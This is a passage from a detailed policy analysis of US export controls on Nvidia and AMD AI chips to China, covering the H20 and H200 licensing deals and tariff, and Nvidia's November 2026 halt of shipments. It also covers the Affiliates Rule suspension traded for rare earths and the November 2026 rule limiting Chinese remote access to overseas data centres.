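The argument depends on whether an H20 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. If Huawei was already selling everything it could make, as Kessler's estimate of its 2025 output suggested, each H20 would give China more computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Sales could still keep programmers loyal to Nvidia in the longer term, but China would get the extra computing power immediately.

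The Chinese government's response can support either side. It presumably discouraged purchases because it saw dependence on Nvidia as a weakness, which suggests that Lutnick was right about the leverage. However, its campaign also showed that it could refuse to become dependent. American policy may have helped it persuade buyers. Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s until the United States cut off the supply without warning in April, and they had reason to expect that it might do so again.

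Even some people who accepted the case for sales could object to the payment. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, argued that it worked against the administration's aim because it would make American chips more expensive relative to Huawei's, according to TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025). This effect might have been small at first, because the companies had written off so much stock that they could have absorbed the cost, but it would have mattered more once they had to make new chips.

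Harrell also objected that the arrangement would encourage the Commerce Department to approve licences for the money, and that the practice could spread to high-bandwidth memory and other goods. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Thea Kendler, who had run export licensing under Biden, knew of no precedent and called the deal "a sort of quid pro quo".

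Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compared accepting a security risk for revenue to cutting the defence budget. Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned against giving the government a reason to license technology that would strengthen Chinese AI. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said the deal suggested that American security principles were for sale.

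The critics' main objection was that a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to China's military. If the H20 was dangerous, the government should have kept blocking it, and if it was harmless, there was no security reason to require a licence. In August Trump took the view that it was harmless, calling it "obsolete" and saying that China already had an equivalent. Four months earlier his officials had been worried about Chinese supercomputers, and they did not publicly explain what had changed.

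A defender could reply that the risk lies between these extremes. Officials often license goods that carry some risk because they think the benefits are greater, and revenue could be one of those benefits. But revenue and risk both grow with sales, so an official who counts the money as a benefit has a reason to approve the largest orders, which are the ones most likely to worry the military.

The administration never withdrew the April licence requirement, and Nvidia still needed permission for each customer, so on paper the control was stricter at the end of 2025 than when Trump took office. The requirement also made it possible for Trump to ask for payment in return for licences.

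Fortune reported that on the August call Kress repeated Nvidia's request to sell China a better chip, a modified version of Blackwell, its newest generation. The dependence argument set no obvious limit on which chips officials should allow, because Huawei's chips would keep improving and Nvidia would need to sell stronger ones to keep its customers.

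## The H200 chip: permission to sell, and Nvidia's decision to stop

In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20, though he never agreed to the company's request to sell Blackwell chips there. He announced on Truth Social, his social network, that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the United States received 25 per cent, up from the 15 per cent he had accepted on the H20. The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

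The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. BIS had previously presumed it would deny any licence to send one to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* suggests that officials had come to believe that selling the H200 but withholding Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips could slow China's effort to replace American technology while preserving the US lead. Huang and Sacks had made much the same argument for the H20.

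### How the 25 per cent cut became an import tariff

Officials never published a rule requiring the 15 per cent payment on the H20. For the H200, the administration wrote the charge into law as a tariff. Trump signed the proclamation on 14 January 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff and a new BIS licensing rule both took effect the next day, and they work together:

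1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings the chip into the United States, because BIS will consider a licence for China on the new terms only if an American laboratory tests the chips and Nvidia exports them from American soil.
3. US customs collects 25 per cent of the chip's value when it enters the country.
4. Nvidia sends the chip on to China under its licence. Companies that import goods and then re-export them can often claim back the duty, a refund called "drawback", but Trump ruled that out for this tariff.

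Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, confirms that every H200 the company ships under the programme will incur the tariff, because its licence requires an inspection in the United States.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups, factories, consumer products and public bodies. The law firm White & Case therefore described the tariff as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States" in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). The White House fact sheet named only Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) noted.

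Trump based the tariff on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. A duty on chips that are about to leave the country does little to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Trump presented the tariff as the first phase of a plan that might later include much broader duties, but the narrow version looks mainly like a way to collect his 25 per cent.

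An import duty also avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on export taxes that made the H20 payment legally doubtful. Its timing is worse for Nvidia, which would have owed a share of H20 revenue only after a sale but owes the H200 duty when the chips reach the United States. If the Chinese government then refuses to let the chips into China, Nvidia cannot get the duty back.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

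The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the Biden-era licence requirement but changed how officials judge some applications. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter sends them from the United States to users in China or Macau. The 2023 limits did not include memory bandwidth.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips, for H200s shipped to China from any country other than the United States, and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, might therefore get a licence to install H200s near Beijing but would probably be refused one for the same chips in Malaysia. BIS did not explain why it treated Chinese companies' operations abroad more strictly than those in China.

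An application also has to meet conditions on supply, testing and customers. If the applicant neither includes the required certification nor promises to provide it before export, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

An exporter may send China no more than 50 per cent of the computing power, measured in TPP, that it has shipped to American customers in the same chip. BIS counts from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could send 500,000 to China. Because past American sales count, the cap left room for large exports immediately. It also rules out a model made only for China, which would have no American sales to count.

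The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. This could have been difficult for Nvidia. According to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), the company told Chinese clients in December 2025 that it planned to add H200 production capacity, at a time when it was concentrating production on Blackwell and Rubin.

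A US-headquartered laboratory must run tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use it until they find another. This lets officials interrupt sales without changing the rule.

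BIS said the testing was an impartial check on exporters' claims. An independent laboratory in Taiwan could presumably take the same measurements, so collecting the tariff was probably part of the reason for bringing the chips to the United States.

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use, for military or intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. It must also describe how the buyer will secure the site and screen remote users, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to give model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the application.

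These checks rely heavily on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia. BIS said it would routinely confirm the certifications, but it cannot easily inspect data centres in China. China's military-civil fusion, which BIS cited in October 2022, also makes it hard to know which buyers serve the armed forces.

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the new policy by saying controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (quoted in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). BIS said the change was needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, though earlier officials had cited national security as their reason for refusing to allow sales of the same chip.

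### The H200 against the ceiling and the H20

The H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 and has faster memory. Its TPP is therefore also about 15,800, or three-quarters of the new ceiling, and its memory bandwidth is about three-quarters of the limit.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | about 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | between 20,800 and 21,000 | between 5,800 and 6,200 |
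| Ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 56,000 | 8,000 |

The tariff and the BIS rule together imply that AMD's MI325X has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,000. The tariff covers two narrow performance bands. One fits the H200, and the other, which must be for the MI325X, starts at 20,800. BIS names the MI325X as a chip below 21,000. Officials thus seem to have set the 21,000 ceiling just high enough to admit AMD's chip. That ceiling is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 that has been enough to require a licence since 2023.

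The H200's advantage over the H20 depends on the task. In the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights answering one user, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the weights and the H200 takes 14.6. For training, where arithmetic speed matters most, the H200 is up to 6.7 times as fast. Trump's decision therefore most helped Chinese companies that wanted to train models, a task the H20 did poorly.

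The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited a country such as Poland to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s over three years, or the same number of H200s, since the two chips have equal TPP. The January rule's cap for China rises with American sales.

### Beijing limits the imports

Nvidia hoped to deliver its first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, using chips it already had. Reuters reported at the time that the Chinese government had not approved any purchases. Officials in Beijing had held emergency meetings about Trump's offer and were considering a requirement that companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. The officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and why, according to Tom's Hardware.

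The American licences came slowly too. In February the US government allowed Nvidia to ship "small amounts" of H200s to specific Chinese customers. When Nvidia published its annual report later that month, it had sold none and did not know whether China would let any in. The US government eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

In July, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly under 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes this to *The Information*, a technology publication. The policy makes sense because Chinese processors compete best in running models, while the H200's advantage is greatest in training.

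Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July. They brought in less than 1 per cent of that quarter's $89 billion of data-centre revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers, a large increase but only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Financial Express cautioned that Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, and its TPP is far below the tariff's bands. If all the sales were H200s and customs valued them at the sale price, the duty would have come to about $600 million. The H20 arrangement would have raised less than $70 million from Nvidia and AMD together.

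Two people told Reuters (via CNA) that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending China's approval of large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At theoretical peak speed, 10,000 H200s would need almost four months to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation at which Biden's officials had wanted to control a model's weights.

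The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion in licensed sales over the two quarters, which would be under $5,500 for each of the 600,000 chips. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in mainland China, or about $37,500 a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate was too high. It is also unclear whether the chips had passed through the United States, and so whether anyone had paid the duty on them.

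Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip server, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that needs no export licence, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The Chinese government was therefore holding back its own companies, as it had with the H20, and some buyers turned to smugglers.

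### Nvidia stops

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

She added that the company's forecast did not include any such sales. Only the halt in shipments was new, since Nvidia had also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in the forecasts it published in May and August. It still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter covered by the August forecast.

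One explanation is that China did not want the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting, and Nvidia could not recover the duty, so it had little reason to send more.

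This does not explain the timing very well, because sales had just risen sharply. Huang, the main advocate of selling to China, had resigned on 12 November over a scandal that partly concerned national security, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* that Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators that it put compliance first. On the day of Kress's statement, Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls.

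The two explanations fit together. The Chinese government had kept the business small enough to give up, and the scandal had made continuing it politically damaging. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, so losing these sales did it little financial harm. A company that needed the Chinese market might have waited for the politics to improve.

### A permission that outlasted the sales

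The January rule did not change when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. BIS can still approve H200 exports case by case, and AMD can still apply to sell the MI325X. Nvidia's next chief executive could resume shipments under existing policy if the company's licences remain valid and China allows the chips in.

The administration kept the licence requirement but relaxed the review policy in exchange for a payment. From January until the summer, the policy was looser than at any time since 2023, yet almost no H200s reached China legally. Sales fell after November because of Nvidia's own decision.

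Opponents of the sales therefore got much of what they wanted without persuading the government, but a halt that depends on Nvidia's caution is easier to reverse than a rule. Members of Congress had disagreed about whether H200 exports helped American companies or a rival, and critics had warned that the chips would strengthen China's AI and its armed forces, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit*. Nvidia also gained little. It had lobbied for months to sell the chip, but the permission produced significant revenue in only one quarter.

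Trump did not treat the halt as a reason to withdraw the permission. In a Fox News interview during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he called the H200 old and "semi-obsolete", and said he would allow sales of Blackwell too in two or three years, because newer chips would have replaced it. He had used the same reasoning in August 2025, when he called the H20 obsolete. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* noted that his term ends in January 2029, so a decision three years away would come after he leaves office.

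Trump's view implies that the United States should sell China chips a generation or two behind its best. This is reasonable if the aim is to stay ahead, provided that China does not make up the difference by buying more of the older chips. It is much less reasonable if the worry is what a chip can do, because an H200 is just as useful for training the kind of dangerous model BIS warned about in 2023 after Nvidia releases a faster chip.

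The B300, a Blackwell chip, is well above the January ceiling. To let Nvidia sell it, BIS would have to raise two numbers in the regulations, which it could do with a single notice. Congress could prevent this, and a bill to block Blackwell sales for at least 18 months had reached the final talks on the annual defence act.

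## Controls traded in the US–China truce: chip-design software and the Affiliates Rule

For the H20 and H200, the Trump administration asked for money in return for permission to sell them. In 2025 it also gave up two controls it had recently imposed, in return for concessions from the Chinese government, as Trump had done with ZTE in 2018. One was a licence requirement for chip-design software, which it withdrew after 40 days. The other was the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed companies own. BIS suspended it after six weeks.

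In both cases China's bargaining power came mostly from rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026).

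### The letters on chip-design software

A modern chip has billions of transistors, so engineers use electronic design automation software to lay it out and check it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market for this software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

On 12 May 2025 the United States and China agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented as a historic deal. On 23 May BIS sent "is informed" letters to Cadence and Siemens. Synopsys received one on 29 May, a day after publishing its financial forecasts, and then suspended those forecasts. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reported that the company's shares lost more than 10 per cent in two days.

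BIS's letter to Cadence required a licence for any sale of design software or related technology involving a party in China, or a Chinese military user anywhere. Exporters could normally send this type of software to most Chinese customers without a licence. BIS told the company that the shipments posed "an unacceptable risk" of military use.

On 23 May BIS gave the same reason to Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company that exports ethane and butane. Chemical companies use ethane mainly to make plastics, and its military value is not obvious. Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) described the letters as part of an effort to restrict goods strategically important to China. Officials may therefore have chosen products China would miss and justified the choice on military grounds.

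Negotiators agreed in London in June that Beijing would loosen its limits on critical minerals and Washington would lift some export controls. BIS withdrew the software and ethane letters on 2 July. By the next day Siemens had restored full access for its Chinese customers (Hemmelgarn 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would get licences for the H20.

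BIS had published no rule, so outsiders learned of the restrictions mainly from company announcements and filings. When BIS lifted them, Export Compliance Daily could not establish whether similar limits on aircraft equipment were still in force (*BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025).

The research firm Trivium China (2025) thought the software ban had looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy, because keeping it would have been so disruptive. The firm doubted that Biden's chip controls were also negotiable, but added that if any president would trade them, it would be Trump.

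### How the Affiliates Rule works

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS published it in the Federal Register (2025) the next day. Until then, a listing covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS found the firm and listed it too. BIS wrote that it had spent considerable effort adding such firms one at a time.

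Under the new rule, any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 per cent faces the same restrictions as its owners. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long applied it to financial sanctions. BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners and follows ownership down through chains of companies. Its own example goes like this:

1. Company A is on the Entity List. Its suppliers need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes denial.
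2. Company B is also listed, but on milder terms. Its suppliers need a licence only for goods on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides case by case.
3. A owns 35 per cent of Company C and B owns 15 per cent. Together they own 50 per cent, so the rule covers C, although C is not on the list.
4. C gets the stricter terms, which are A's. This would be so even if A owned 15 per cent and B owned 35.
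5. C owns 50 per cent of Company D, so the rule covers D as well, also on A's terms.

D would face a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR, even though A's indirect share of D is only 17.5 per cent (35 per cent of 50 per cent) and A and B together hold 25 per cent. If A were Huawei, the 2020 foreign direct product rule would also apply to C, so a factory in Taiwan could need a licence to send chips to C.

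If B owned 14 per cent of C instead of 15, the total would be 49 per cent and the rule would cover neither C nor D. A listed company could therefore free an affiliate from the rule by selling a small stake in it while keeping control through board seats. BIS tells exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign, but neither triggers the restrictions automatically. BIS also asked the public whether to lower the threshold.

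Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalise them for an illegal sale even if they did not know about the ownership. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but does not know how much, it has to find out, use an applicable exception or apply for a licence. Ownership is difficult to establish in places where the records are not public.

### Rare earths and the Busan agreement

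Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. China was claiming authority over goods made in other countries, as the United States does, though the usual American threshold for goods going to China is 25 per cent.

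Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Instead, he and Xi reached an agreement in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its "rare-earth licensing regime", according to NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit. A Breakdown*. The Chinese statement paired the same two measures.

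The wider deal covered tariffs, soybeans, port fees and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House also said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The Chinese statement did not mention those older controls.

A year later, the Chinese account looked more accurate. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use remained, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* reported that rare-earth shipments were still well below their level before the trade war intensified in 2025.

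The American commitments published after Busan did not cover the 2022 chip thresholds or equipment controls. Trump traded the Affiliates Rule, which was a month old and which companies had barely begun to adapt to. He relaxed the H200 policy separately a few weeks later.

### A suspension that ends by itself

BIS carried out the American side of the truce in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The notice removed the Affiliates Rule's text from the EAR on 10 November 2025 and scheduled the same text to return on 10 November 2026. The rule would therefore come back automatically unless officials published another notice to keep it suspended.

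Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which went unenforced while its text stayed in the regulations, the Affiliates Rule was removed from the regulations for a fixed period, so exporters could lawfully ignore it until its return date.

On 23 September 2026, Bessent announced that the two countries had extended their truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. He had just met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent did not say what would happen to the Affiliates Rule, and neither did BIS for six weeks. In the meantime, companies were "left to assume" that the suspension would continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

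The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the extension on 5 November, five days before the rule was due to return. The extension did not change the rule or settle whether the threshold would be lowered. The law firm Dechert, in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), saw the extension as a sign that the administration was willing to adjust important export controls as part of its trade diplomacy.

### Useful leverage or a lesson in retaliation

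The argument for trading controls is that they can win concessions that tariffs cannot. American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths in 2025 and could not quickly replace them. Washington had the software letters to offer in June and the Affiliates Rule in October. Withdrawing a control also does not prevent the US from threatening it again, as Trump did with software three months after BIS lifted the ban.

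The truce also gives companies time to stockpile rare earths and look for other suppliers, which should gradually weaken China's position. China can use the same months to replace American software and machines.

The gains look smaller given what China had done beforehand. It imposed its April controls after Trump's tariffs and its October controls just after the Affiliates Rule. The Busan exchange mainly suspended a new Chinese measure and a new American one, which left both governments roughly where they had been in September.

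Trading away controls also harms security if BIS's stated reasons for them were sincere. In September 2025 BIS wrote that its old approach to subsidiaries was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American interests. In November it returned to that approach for a year, saying only that it would continue to evaluate the matter. Either the government accepted a real danger in exchange for minerals, or BIS had overstated the danger.

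Critics also say such deals show Beijing that retaliation works. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said China gained an easing of the technology embargo while the United States "gained nothing" strategically, according to Daily Sabah. After 2025, Chinese officials could reasonably expect that restricting rare earths would make Washington negotiate over export controls.

China's retaliation predates these two deals. It had restricted some minerals since 2023, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA reported that observers widely saw the ban as a response to Biden's chip controls of that month. But China has not always retaliated with its strongest measures. When BIS issued its rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but eight days later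 it extended its suspension of the mineral ban.

China did tighten other export controls. On 30 November it announced that exporters would need licences for certain walking robots and their components from 29 December, according to the German market report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*. Limits on some AI and biotechnology products were to follow. These measures threaten American factories less immediately than a cut in rare earth supplies would, so China may be trying to respond without ending the truce.

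To comply with the Affiliates Rule, an exporter has to buy ownership data, check its customers and rewrite contracts. A company that did this promptly in October 2025 paid for a system it did not need for the next year, while one that waited saved the money. In autumn 2026 lawyers were still urging clients to prepare. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* warned companies not to treat the extension as a reason for further delay, which suggests some had already put it off.

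Chinese companies have also had time to adjust. A listed company has known since September 2025 that it can take a subsidiary out of the rule's reach by reducing its stake below 50 per cent. Chinese chip designers learned that they could suddenly lose access to their main software, which gives them a reason to try Chinese alternatives even though they can buy from American suppliers again.

These effects follow from using controls as leverage. A control is useful in bargaining only if the other government believes the president will lift it, but companies that believe the same have less reason to adapt their business to it.

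### What Shenzhen left open

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit, for the third time that year. Before the meeting, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the most important question was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January. He also thought export controls had replaced tariffs as the main subject of dispute.

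The meeting did not produce an extension. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" but set no timetable. They had already negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods, but the first official accounts gave no start date for the cuts, NDTV reported. The Chinese account did not mention the truce, rare earths, semiconductor restrictions or Nvidia.

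Six days later, the US government announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including a 20 per cent rate for China. The German market report *US-China-Handel* described an alternative rate of up to 40 per cent if the truce fails. The public comment period closes on 5 January and hearings start on 25 January, so the administration cannot impose these tariffs before the truce runs out.

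Several suspensions end in January 2027 unless the governments extend them:

| Measure | Imposed by | Suspension runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January |
| Additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods | China | 10 January |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 January |

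Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the first of these dates. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats to press the administration for strict controls on advanced AI chips once the new Congress takes office in January, according to the syndicated report NDTV carried. If Trump wants to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended to help secure a larger deal, BIS will have to publish a third suspension notice.

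## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

On 16 November 2026, eleven days after extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, BIS released an interim final rule that restricts how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies. The rule, in force since 19 November, also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

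### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

Chinese companies needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips abroad, but they could rent them. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for a data centre in Johor, a customer in Beijing could send its data there over the internet, train a model and download the weights, while the chips stayed in Malaysia in the owner's possession.

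BIS had advised that this kind of cloud service was outside its regulations. WilmerHale quotes the agency's reasoning that a cloud provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to its customer. In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers to treat a data centre's training of AI models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Chinese customers could still use such services for ordinary commercial training.

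Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) mentions a Chinese company whose engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to develop models on American chips there and take the models home. According to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*, the New York Times alleged in November 2026 that Alibaba was using Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL, which called the allegations speculative. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were trying that month to reserve capacity abroad before a rule arrived.

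### The limit of 12 million TPP

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit also applies to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or H200s, or about 214 of the newer B300s, based on each chip's TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the figure at 330 "more advanced" chips, which implies a TPP of about 36,000 each. The number of chips needed to reach the limit will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the limit.

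The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit of 12 million. Even at their theoretical peak, chips at that limit would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence for research or a modest service, but not enough at a single site to train a leading model.

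BIS adds up the computing power that all Chinese customers of a data centre can use. Ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each there would together exceed the limit. A Chinese company could apparently stay within it while renting 2,100 H100s, if it rented 700 from each of three unconnected operators.

The three sites would count as one if they were "linked data centres", meaning that they share work and data over a network as a single system. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Each site is below the limit, at 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, their combined total is 14.2 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

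BIS will review these applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so the written rules are still more lenient about renting chips than about buying them.

### Customer checks and changes of use

Exporters cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS expects them to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, the exporter cannot simply ship, though lawyers differ on the effect of the refusal. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use, while National Law Review describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

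The checks also cover what customers do for their own clients. If a company in Singapore rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, BIS treats the Chinese company as having access to the chips. Morrison Foerster says a supplier cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because BIS has withdrawn the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

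The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Finland buys 3,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, BIS treats the rental as a transfer that needs its authorisation. This holds even if the operator is American or had no part in importing the chips.

BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which are tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. The supplier must file a report with BIS. The exception probably matters to Chinese companies that run shopping and video apps abroad. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it excludes any system that includes an AI model that can generate new content. A shop that added a language model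 to its recommendations would lose the exception, even if the model only helped to sort products.

### The February deadline and a claim about the past

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Companies that hurried to reserve capacity before the rule gained about three months unless their data centres get licences.

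BIS did not define "significant". A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that it means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out that BIS also did not say which prohibition the operator would be breaking without a licence.

A claim in the rule's introduction could affect many more companies. The 2023 requirement covers exports "for" a company based in China, and BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Under this reading, which has no minimum size, a supplier that sent 200 H100s to a Malaysian data centre in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 150 of them, would have broken the law.

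BIS advises companies to report their own violations of the requirement. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The assertions are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice that computing services were outside the regulations. BIS had made a similar claim about the past in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

### Licences for five countries

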